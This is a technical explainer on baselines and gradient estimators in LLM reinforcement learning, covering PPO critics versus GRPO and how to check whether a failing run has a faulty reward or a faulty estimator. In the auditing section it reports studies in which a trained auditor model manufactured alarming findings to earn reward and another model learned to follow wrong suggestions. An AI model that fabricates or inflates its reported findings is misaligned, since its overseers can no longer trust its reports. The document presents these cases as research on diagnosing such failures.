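In the terminal tasks, an agent runs commands in a sandbox, and hidden tests grade the result. PPO sampled one answer per prompt and GRPO up to 16. The critics in the language-model runs were pretrained on the initial policy's answers. They also received information hidden from the policy: the reference answer and solution in mathematics, and the grading tests and target state in the terminal tasks.

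The table gives average test scores. A larger $\alpha$ means less reliance on the critic.

| Task and batch size | GRPO | PPO, $\alpha = 0.1$ | PPO, $\alpha = 0.5$ | PPO, $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, 4 | 40.3 | 42.4 | 43.0 | 41.5 |
| Mathematics, 16 | 43.3 | 44.7 | 45.2 | 44.3 |
| Mathematics, 64 | 44.9 | 45.9 | 45.7 | 45.8 |
| Mathematics, 256 | 46.5 | 46.0 | 47.3 | 47.2 |
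| Mathematics, 1,024 | 48.3 | 46.3 | 48.1 | 47.9 |
| Mathematics, 4,096 | 48.1 | 46.9 | 48.2 | 48.1 |
| Terminal, 128 | 29.1 | not run | 33.8 | 32.0 |
| Terminal, 512 | 32.9 | not run | 37.5 | 38.8 |
| Terminal, 2,048 | 38.9 | not run | 39.1 | 38.5 |

In mathematics, the best PPO variant led GRPO by 2.7 points with batches of 4 and 1.9 points with batches of 16. In the terminal tasks, PPO led by up to 5.9 points, and the methods were level at a batch size of 2,048. The results for $\alpha = 0.1$ look like those of a biased estimator, because that variant beat GRPO at the smallest batches but gained less than a point between batch sizes of 256 and 4,096, while GRPO gained 1.6.

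GRPO's group baseline is very noisy at the smallest batch sizes, which explains part of PPO's lead there. A batch of four answers, for example, fits only two groups of two. The terminal results come from one training run per method and batch size. Their standard errors measure variation between repeated evaluations of the same model, not between training runs, so the 5.9-point lead is less certain than it looks.

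In the control tasks, GRPO matched or beat PPO in 15 of 18 comparisons at the largest batch size. PPO with $\lambda = 1$ scored within 0.004 of PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ at every batch size, on a scale from 0 to 1, so light bootstrapping did no better in these tasks than using the critic only as a baseline.

### Longer tasks need larger batches

The linear limit on REINFORCE's variance also limits its noise scale. For $H$ actions, with $C$ the cap on each action's expected squared score length and $g$ the true gradient, the bound is

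$$\nu \le \frac{C\,H}{\|g\|^2} - 1$$

If rewards accumulate over the episode instead of arriving once at the end, the total can grow with $H$, its square with $H^2$, and the bound on the variance with $H^3$. Multiplying both noise scales by the same factor multiplies the crossover $B^\star$ by that factor.

The control tasks were Pendulum, which swings up and balances a pole, and HalfCheetah, a running robot with more joints to control. Wei and colleagues measured GRPO's noise scale in both, without dividing by the group's standard deviation:

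| Task and horizon | GRPO's noise scale | Against PPO with $\alpha = 0.1$ | Against PPO with $\alpha = 1.5$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pendulum, 5 | 13 | GRPO leads from 4 | GRPO leads from 4 |
| Pendulum, 25 | 447 | GRPO leads from 256 | GRPO leads from 1,024 |
| Pendulum, 200 | 533 | GRPO leads from 65,536 | Tie at 65,536 |
| HalfCheetah, 5 | 144 | GRPO leads from 16 | GRPO leads from 16 |
| HalfCheetah, 25 | 1,949 | GRPO leads from 4,096 | PPO leads at 16,384, the largest batch |
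| HalfCheetah, 200 | 4,032 | No PPO lead from 256, tie at 65,536 | PPO leads at 65,536, the largest batch |

When the horizon grew eightfold, from 25 to 200 actions, GRPO's noise scale only doubled in HalfCheetah and rose by a fifth in Pendulum, partly because the true gradient also got longer. Over the same range in Pendulum, the crossover with the heavily bootstrapped PPO moved from 256 to 65,536. A shift this large is consistent with the formula, in which the crossover also depends on PPO's noise scale and on both alignments.

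### Gradient measurements exist only for the control tasks

Wei and colleagues measured alignment and noise scale directly only in the control tasks, where the policies are small enough for exact gradients and about two million trajectories give a reliable reference. In mathematics, they compared compressed gradients with a reference, but only to check the choice of group size. Scores in the language-model runs followed the predicted pattern, but nobody has shown that alignment and noise scale caused it. Those runs also used AdamW and slightly old samples, which both weaken the link between a gradient's cosine and the progress it produces.

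In the control tasks, the formula predicted the cosine at smaller batch sizes well, using values of $c$ and $\nu$ estimated from batches of 65,536. The median error was 0.003 in HalfCheetah and 0.015 in Pendulum. In HalfCheetah, from update 500 onward, every PPO estimator had lower alignment than GRPO, and the heavily bootstrapped one lost more alignment as training went on. PPO had the lower noise scale in 66 of 90 comparisons. In the other 24, it had lower alignment without any reduction in relative noise.

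Indirect evidence suggests that noise also dominates in language models. *When Do Larger Batches Help Scale LLM Reinforcement Learning?* (2026) trained PPO with batches of 256 to 2,048 answers and found that the length of the policy's gradient fell roughly as $B^{-0.47}$. Pure noise would give $B^{-0.5}$, and a gradient with little noise would hardly shrink. Under the length formula above, an exponent of $-0.47$ in the middle of that range corresponds to a noise scale of about 12,000 answers. This figure is rough because runs with different batch sizes also train different policies. The critic's gradient stayed about the same length and was noisier, so a batch size that suits the policy may not suit the critic.

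### What the critic costs

A critic requires extra training and memory. *VinePPO* (Kazemnejad, Aghajohari and colleagues, 2024) puts the memory for a 7-billion-parameter critic and its optimizer at 112 GB. To see whether the better gradient justifies the extra resources, Wei and colleagues estimated the GPU time for each language-model run.

On the terminal tasks, PPO with $\alpha = 0.5$ and batches of 128 took 91 GPU-hours and scored 33.8. GRPO needed batches of 512 and 342 GPU-hours to reach 32.9. With batches of 2,048, GRPO matched PPO's score with 18% to 29% less compute. In mathematics, GRPO with batches of 1,024 had the highest average score and used less compute than any run with larger batches.

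These totals leave out the critic's initial training, which took about half a GPU-hour in mathematics and about 50 in the terminal tasks. Adding all 50 to a single run raises PPO's total from 91 to 141 GPU-hours, still well under half of GRPO's 342. The totals also leave out processor time for running the sandboxes, which grows with the number of attempts, so including it would make large batches less favorable. Generating attempts took about 80% of GRPO's GPU time on the terminal tasks, so using fewer samples saved a lot of GPU time.

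### Whether the critic is accurate enough

A critic doesn't always beat a group baseline when the batch is small. In *Le Critique*, Venkatraman, Dinot and Aitchison (2026) trained 4-billion-parameter models with batches of 64 or 128 and $\lambda = 1$. An ordinary critic beat the group mean on a mixture of reasoning puzzles, but did slightly worse at predicting the inputs and outputs of programs and clearly worse on Sudoku. They trained their critics for only 20 steps before the policy started to learn, while Wei and colleagues trained theirs for at least 200.

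The usual measure of a critic is explained variance, $1 - \text{Var}(R-V)/\text{Var}(R)$, which is 1 for perfect predictions and 0 for a constant prediction. It can be high even if the critic's predictions ignore the answer. Suppose the policy solves half the prompts 95% of the time and the other half 5% of the time. A critic that predicts 0.95 or 0.05 from the prompt alone, and keeps that prediction throughout the answer, has an explained variance of 0.81.

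Kazemnejad and colleagues found that PPO critics with explained variances between 0.7 and 0.9 picked the best of five possible next steps hardly more often than chance for most of training. They sampled the five steps from the same point in a solution and estimated each step's true value from 256 continuations. The critics' errors also grew toward the end of the solution.

How much the critic's accuracy matters depends on $\lambda$. With $\lambda = 1$, the critic serves only as a baseline, and one that accurately estimates the prompt's difficulty is about as good as a large group. With a low $\lambda$, the difference between the critic's neighboring predictions becomes the learning signal, so a critic that can't rank next steps sends the gradient in the wrong direction.

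**Better training for the critic** made a large difference in *VAPO*. On the competition problems of AIME 2024, its 32-billion-parameter model scored 60, against 50 for DAPO, which has no critic. Without the critic's initial training, the score fell to 11. The critic also learned from the actual rewards ($\lambda = 1$) while the policy used a lower $\lambda$, and the score was 33 without this separation. But *VAPO* also added a supervised loss on right answers, which DAPO lacks. Removing that loss lowered the score to 54, so the critic may account for only about 4 of the 10 points. *VAPO* used $\alpha = 0.05$ and batches of 512, a range where Wei and colleagues' most heavily bootstrapped PPO no longer beat GRPO. The two studies differ in model size, answer length and much else, so neither refutes the other.

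Another remedy is to give the critic extra information. At $\lambda = 1$, this leaves the gradient unbiased if the information is independent of the next token, given the text so far. A reference answer meets this condition, as do the other answers in the group and their rewards, but the rest of the answer being evaluated does not. In Venkatraman and colleagues' experiments, training with such critics gave the highest training reward in every setting, and the gain was largest on Sudoku, where the critic saw the solved grid. In Wei and colleagues' mathematics runs, however, giving the critic the reference solution changed average test accuracy by at most 0.3 points. The critic with the solution explained 97% of the variance at the last token, compared with 53% for the critic without it, but the two performed almost identically at the start of an answer.

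A run can also **do without the second network**. Kazemnejad and colleagues restarted the policy from each reasoning step, sampled nine continuations and used their mean reward as the value. This estimate is unbiased, and the method beat PPO, GRPO and RLOO on GSM8K and MATH with both models they tried. With a 1.1-billion-parameter model, each update took up to five times as long as PPO's, but training reached PPO's best accuracy in a third of the time. With a 7-billion-parameter model, each update took up to twice as long, and training reached PPO's best accuracy in two thirds of the time. *GRPO-λ* (Parthasarathi, Reymond and colleagues, 2025) imitates $\lambda$ without a critic or extra continuations, and reports an average gain of more than 3 points over GRPO on five mathematics benchmarks. But every token in an answer still has the same group advantage, which the first update on a batch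 only multiplies by a weight that depends on the token's distance from the end. With $\lambda = 0.99$, that weight is 1 for the last token and nearly 100 for tokens far from the end. So the gain comes from weighting positions differently, not from identifying which tokens mattered.

### A rule for choosing

The first quantity to measure is the group estimator's noise scale at the planned settings. This can be done by freezing a checkpoint, computing gradients for several batches at each of two batch sizes, and averaging their squared lengths at each size before any clipping by length. Suppose the averages are 5 at a batch size of 256 and 2 at 1,024. Quadrupling the batch cuts the noise part to a quarter, so at 256 noise contributed 4 and the signal 1. The noise scale is the ratio of noise to signal times the batch size, or $4 \times 256 = 1{,}024$ answers. The group estimator's cosine is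 89% of its ceiling when the batch is four times the noise scale, 71% when they are equal, and 45% when the batch is a quarter of the noise scale.

| Situation | Choice |
|---|---|
| Batch at least four times the noise scale | Group baseline |
| Batch below the noise scale, attempts expensive, time to train the critic first | Critic, with $\lambda$ at or just below 1 |
| Batch below the noise scale, critic untested | Mixture of group mean and critic |
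| Only one answer per prompt | Critic |

The cutoffs come from the cosine formula, not from a language-model experiment. Between the cutoffs, the choice should depend on how much compute each attempt takes. A short trial of the critic and the group baseline at equal compute is better evidence than the formula.

How far below 1 to set $\lambda$ depends on the length of the answers. Venkatraman and colleagues compared $\lambda = 1$ with 0.999888 on answers of up to 8,192 tokens, and the lower value clearly improved training reward with both kinds of critic. A search that tries only 0.95 and 1 would miss this improvement. At 0.999888, the first token of the longest answers keeps 40% of the reward's weight, which corresponds to an $\alpha$ of about 1.1.

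TETHER mixes the two baselines as $(1-\rho)\,b + \rho V$, where $b$ is the leave-one-out mean and $V$ is the critic's prediction. It starts at $\rho = 0$ and refits $\rho$ after each batch so that the mixture best predicts the rewards. It uses the new $\rho$ only from the next batch on, because using a value fitted to the current rewards would bias the gradient. TETHER beat the ordinary critic on all four tasks and fell short of the group mean only on Sudoku, so it is the safer way to introduce a critic into a GRPO run that already works.

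## Finding out whether the reward or the estimator is at fault

A faulty reward and a faulty estimator can produce the same symptoms. If a model's answers keep getting longer, the reward may favor length, or it may be that the reward is correct but the estimator divides by length. Measuring the reward takes much less compute than measuring gradients, so it comes first.

### Measure the intended reward

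One check is to sample fresh answers from the current policy to a fixed set of held-out prompts at regular checkpoints and average the raw reward, without subtracting a baseline, normalizing or filtering. If the objective includes a KL penalty, the measurement should subtract it at its intended weight, because a penalty that works properly can lower the reward. The training log can't replace this measurement, because a run that filters groups may log only the groups whose answers got different rewards, and an asynchronous run logs rewards for answers from an older policy.

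For a right-or-wrong reward, sampling eight answers to each of 500 prompts gives the mean reward on those prompts with a standard error of at most 0.8 percentage points. The difference in mean reward between two checkpoints has a standard error of at most 1.1 points.

**If the reward rises while behavior gets worse**, the reward is the first thing to check. In *Training Alignment Auditors via Reinforcement Learning*, Rosu and Wang (2026) trained a model to investigate other models for hidden behaviors. When they rewarded it for how concerning its findings were, or for investigating targets with a planted behavior, it learned to manufacture alarming findings or to state conclusions it hadn't established. A better gradient estimate would only have taught it to do this faster. A reward that compared two investigations of the same target was more robust.

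Comparing the scores of good and bad answers to the same prompts can confirm a fault in the reward. If the bad answers score at least as high as the good ones, the reward is wrong. If the good answers score clearly higher, the estimator may be at fault, because a biased estimator can raise the average reward while making some answers worse.

If the reward stalls or falls, the cause may be a lack of signal, the step size or the estimator. Counting the groups of responses with differing rewards shows whether there is a signal. The step size can be tested by retraining from a checkpoint saved before the problem began, with a tenth of the learning rate and ten times as many updates. For small steps, this makes about the same progress with a tenth of the harm from noise. If the reward now rises, the steps were too large for that batch size. If it still falls, the average update probably points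 the wrong way.

### Enumerate a toy policy

The next test runs the training code's loss function on a policy with only a few possible answers. Listing every answer gives the exact policy gradient. If the groups are small, listing every possible group also gives the estimator's exact average, so any difference in direction between the two is bias rather than noise.

For example, suppose the reward is again 1 for a right answer, 0 for declining and $-9$ for a wrong answer. A policy answers half the time, with one parameter controlling whether it answers, and 80% of its answers are right. Answering then earns $-1$ on average, and the true gradient is $-0.25$, so the policy should answer less often. Groups of two have only nine possible pairs of outcomes. Averaging the GRPO update over them, with division by the standard deviation, gives $+0.15$, which would train the policy to answer more often.

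This example has a single parameter, so it can reveal only a wrong sign or a wrong size. Most of the other biases require a richer toy policy:

- For division by the standard deviation, use two prompts with different success rates that compete for a shared parameter.
- For division by length, use right answers of different lengths and wrong answers of different lengths.
- For KL penalties and token-level ratios, use answers of at least two tokens.
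- For clipping, let an older version of the policy generate the samples.

A test that leaves out one of these features can miss the corresponding bias. Zhang and Ba compared KL estimators in a synthetic setting where the tokens were independent by design. Their comparison isolates the bias and variance of the estimate at one token, but it can't show whether a penalty accounts for the divergence that a token causes later.

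You can check a learned baseline by averaging the baseline times the score over all the toy policy's answers. If the result isn't zero, training can end at a suboptimal policy, as *Your Language Model is Its Own Critic* (2026) warns.

A toy policy can be fairly large. In *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026) trained one with 512 prompts and 16 possible answers to each, and calculated its expected reward exactly throughout 2,000 GRPO updates. But a toy test doesn't cover disagreement between the sampling and training engines, and measuring how large a bias is in the real model requires gradients from that model.

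### Agreement between two batches measures only noise

A common check is to compute the gradient on two independent batches at the same weights and take the cosine between them. Write $\mu$ for the estimator's average, $\nu$ for its noise scale and $B$ for the batch size. The noise in one batch is unrelated to the noise in the other, so the inner product of the two gradients averages $\|\mu\|^2$. The squared length of each averages $\|\mu\|^2(1+\nu/B)$. Dividing gives

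$$\mathbb{E}\left[\cos(\hat g_1, \hat g_2)\right] \approx \frac{1}{1+\nu/B}$$

A cosine of 0.2 at a batch size of 512 therefore implies a noise scale of $512 \times (1/0.2 - 1) = 2{,}048$ answers.

The true gradient doesn't appear in this formula, so the cosine between two batches doesn't measure their alignment with it. In the example with declining, two large batches would point in almost the same direction, and both would be wrong. Wei and colleagues give a batch's cosine with the true gradient as $c/\sqrt{1+\nu/B}$, which is $c\sqrt{0.2}$, or about $0.45\,c$, when $\nu/B = 4$. That is about 0.45 if the average estimate is perfectly aligned with the true gradient ($c = 1$) and about $-0.45$ if it points the opposite way ($c = -1$).

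The two batches should contain different prompts, because otherwise the result leaves out the noise from the choice of prompts. The comparison should also use raw gradients rather than AdamW's updates, because AdamW's running average makes successive updates similar even when the new gradients are mostly noise.

### Compare with an unbiased reference

Measuring bias requires a second estimator that is known to be unbiased. A suitable reference uses fresh samples, a leave-one-out baseline and a constant length divisor, without clipping or division by the standard deviation. Its samples should come from the same distribution that the trainer differentiates, or be weighted by whole-answer importance ratios. If the run has a KL penalty, the reference must also include the correct gradient of that penalty.

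The reference is also noisy. With a noise scale of 2,000, it takes about 8,500 answers to bring its cosine with the true gradient to 0.9. *GradAlign* (2026), which selects training problems by how well their gradients match those of validation problems, illustrates how many samples such comparisons need. It computed the similarity scores twice with different random seeds:

| Answers sampled per problem | Correlation between the two sets of scores |
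|---|---|
| 32 | 0.30 |
| 128 | 0.49 |
| 512 | 0.79 |

*GradAlign* treats 0.49 as good enough because it only has to rank problems, but an audit has to estimate the angle, which is harder.

One can correct for the noise instead of trying to eliminate it. Compute two gradients with the estimator under test, $a_1$ and $a_2$, and two with the reference, $r_1$ and $r_2$, all from independent batches. Then

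$$c \approx \frac{\overline{\langle a_i, r_j \rangle}}{\sqrt{\langle a_1, a_2\rangle\,\langle r_1, r_2\rangle}}$$

where the numerator averages the inner products over the four pairs of one test gradient and one reference gradient. Each inner product is between independent batches, so its noise averages to zero. Any one of them can still be far off, so it is best to average each over many repetitions before dividing.

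Suppose two test batches have a cosine of 0.2 with each other, two reference batches have 0.3, and a test batch and a reference batch have 0.12. If gradient lengths are stable, the cosines can replace the inner products, and the alignment is about $0.12/\sqrt{0.2 \times 0.3} = 0.49$, which indicates a severe bias. If the cosine between test and reference were 0.24 instead, the alignment would be about 0.98, even though 0.24 is also a low cosine.

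### Bias and variance measured during training

*A Good Self-Teacher Meets the Student Where They Are* (Ardywibowo, Dalal and Jiao, 2026) tracks bias and variance throughout training in self-distillation, where one model is both student and teacher, and the teacher also sees privileged information such as a worked solution. One method, OPSD, trains the student to match the teacher's token probabilities on the student's own answers, without a reward. The paper's own method, JOLT, also trains the teacher, using rewards and a KL penalty that keeps it close to the student. A variant, JOLT+, also rewards the student directly.

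They trained Qwen3-0.6B on MATH and took measurements at the start and at eight later points up to step 75. At each point they froze the weights and used eight batches of eight problems. For each batch they computed 32 independent gradient estimates, $g_1,\dots,g_{32}$, with eight answers per problem. The reference, $g_{\text{ref}}$, was the average of eight REINFORCE gradients, each from 512 answers per problem. With $\bar g$ for the mean of the 32 estimates, they calculated

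$$\text{squared bias} = \|\bar g - g_{\text{ref}}\|^2, \qquad \text{variance} = \frac{1}{31}\sum_{k=1}^{32}\|g_k - \bar g\|^2$$

GRPO's gradient error was mostly variance. OPSD had low variance, but its bias grew during training. JOLT and JOLT+ also had low variance, with much less bias than OPSD. OPSD's accuracy rose faster than GRPO's at first and then leveled off, which fits this pattern. OPSD ended at 61.2% on MATH, compared with 68.4% for GRPO and 72.1% for JOLT. The gradient measurements come from one run per method, so they don't prove that growing bias caused the plateau.

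The measured squared bias also includes noise. On average it equals the true squared bias plus 1/32 of the variance, plus the variance of the reference. The reference's variance ranged from 7% to 66% of its squared length, so in the worst case most of that squared length was noise. Subtracting estimates of both variance terms would remove this error on average.

Scale also affects the results. The measured JOLT gradient includes a weight of 0.1, which divides its variance by 100 without changing its direction. Ardywibowo and colleagues therefore repeated the comparison with every gradient rescaled to length 1. At the checkpoints they tested, the distillation gradient had a higher average cosine similarity with the reference than the reward gradient did, even in the model trained with OPSD.

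This is consistent with OPSD's growing bias. Each estimate used only 64 answers, few enough that low noise can outweigh poor alignment, as it did for critics at small batch sizes. The average cosine of single estimates reflects both noise and bias, which the formula with four gradients separates.

The references for one checkpoint required about 262,000 answers, 27 times as many as the whole 150-step GRPO run on MATH. An audit of a larger model could probably cover only one or two checkpoints, taken from shortly before and after the reward stopped rising.

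### Change one component at a time

Training is the only way to find out whether a bias in the gradient matters for the trained model. The first step is a clean run that uses the unbiased reference estimator and the same reward, data, initial weights and random seed as the failing run. If the clean run fails in the same way, the estimator is probably not the cause, provided the batch is large enough to average out the reference estimator's noise. If it succeeds, the next step is to add the original components back one at a time until the failure returns.

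Some failures occur only when two components are present together. For example, runs with a KL penalty in the reward were stable without division by the group's standard deviation and collapsed with it. If no single component brings the failure back, the next step is to try pairs.

Using the same seed gives both runs the same prompts and first answers. After the first update, the policies and their answers differ, so a single pair of runs can still differ by chance. Several seeds are necessary, especially if the effect is small. The updates should also be about the same size in both runs.

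Even a well-controlled comparison can leave two explanations for its result. Ardywibowo and colleagues removed the teacher's training from JOLT+ and kept the student's loss weights, number of answers and schedule the same. Accuracy on MATH at step 75 was 66.5% without the teacher's training and 73.8% with it. Training the teacher helped, but because the teacher and the student share parameters, the student may have improved through better guidance or directly through the teacher's training.

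### Symptoms and confirming tests

The symptom often suggests which component to change first:

| Symptom | Likely cause | Confirming test |
|---|---|---|
| Forecasts become overconfident while accuracy holds steady | Division by the group's standard deviation | Remove only that division and compare calibration and held-out reward |
| Wrong answers get longer | Division by answer length | Use a constant divisor and compare wrong answers on prompts that both runs fail |
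| The policy drifts from the reference model despite a KL penalty | $k_1$ in the loss or $k_3$ in the reward | Set task rewards to zero, start away from the reference and see whether the divergence falls |
| The policy moves consistently under random rewards | Clipping on reused samples | Train with and without clipping over several seeds |
| The reward collapses as the effective sample size falls | Old samples, or disagreement between the engines | Send the sampler new weights after every update, and if the collapse remains, make the engines' outputs match |

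A faulty reward can also cause overconfidence or longer answers. For overconfidence, one can calculate whether an accurate forecast earns a higher average reward than a bolder one, as it does under the log-likelihood. A reward that only checks whether the forecast is on the correct side of 50% fails this test because it gives forecasts of 70% and 99% the same score. For longer answers, one can add irrelevant text to a sample of answers and see whether their scores rise.

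### Attributing a change in behavior to a training pressure

Behavior sometimes gets worse even when the reward and the estimator are both sound. *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (Apollo Research, 3 December 2026) introduces Trait Selection Decomposition for such cases, a framework that describes quantitatively which training pressures make a model's trait more common. Apollo Research reports testing it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework is meant to help developers find and address the pressures behind misaligned traits.

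Soubki and colleagues approach the same problem with an equation that George Price published in evolutionary biology in 1970. Let $s(y)$ measure how strongly an answer shows some trait, such as flattery, and let $\omega(y)$ be the answer's probability after an update divided by its probability before. The average of $\omega$ under the old policy is 1, so the change in the trait's average level is

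$$\Delta T = \mathbb{E}[\omega s] - \mathbb{E}[s] = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

A trait becomes more common if the update raises the probability of the answers that have it, whether or not the reward has anything to do with the trait.

They tested this by training Qwen2.5-0.5B-Instruct on multiple-choice arithmetic. Each prompt included a suggested answer, and the reward depended only on whether the model's answer was correct. The suggestions were right between 10% and 90% of the time, depending on the run. Models trained with suggestions that were right at least half the time followed almost every wrong suggestion in the tests. When the suggestions were right 10% or 25% of the time, or absent, the final effect was close to zero. The equation's estimate of the total change was within 0.033 of the measured value in every condition.

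The problem in this experiment was in the training prompts, where the suggestion was right half the time. With four options, that is twice as accurate as a random guess, so a weak model could learn to rely on the suggestion even when trained with the exact gradient. The reward was correct, and the estimator may not have been at fault either. When the reward rises and behavior worsens, an audit should therefore check the prompts as well as the reward.

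The equation can also help to separate the estimator's effect from everything else. From one checkpoint, make one update with the original estimator and another with the clean one, using the same batch, and call the resulting probability ratios $\omega_{\text{orig}}$ and $\omega_{\text{clean}}$. Then

$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega_{\text{clean}}, s) + \text{Cov}(\omega_{\text{orig}} - \omega_{\text{clean}}, s)$$

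When the terms are averaged over many batches and the updates are about the same size, the left-hand term is the change that the reward and the prompts would produce anyway, and the right-hand term is the change caused by the original estimator's bias.

The equation holds for any update, so a close match between its estimate and the measured change is evidence that the sampling was accurate, not that a theory of why the trait spread is correct. The equation also doesn't predict later changes. Because $\omega$ is a ratio computed over the whole answer, the method works best on short answers and single updates.
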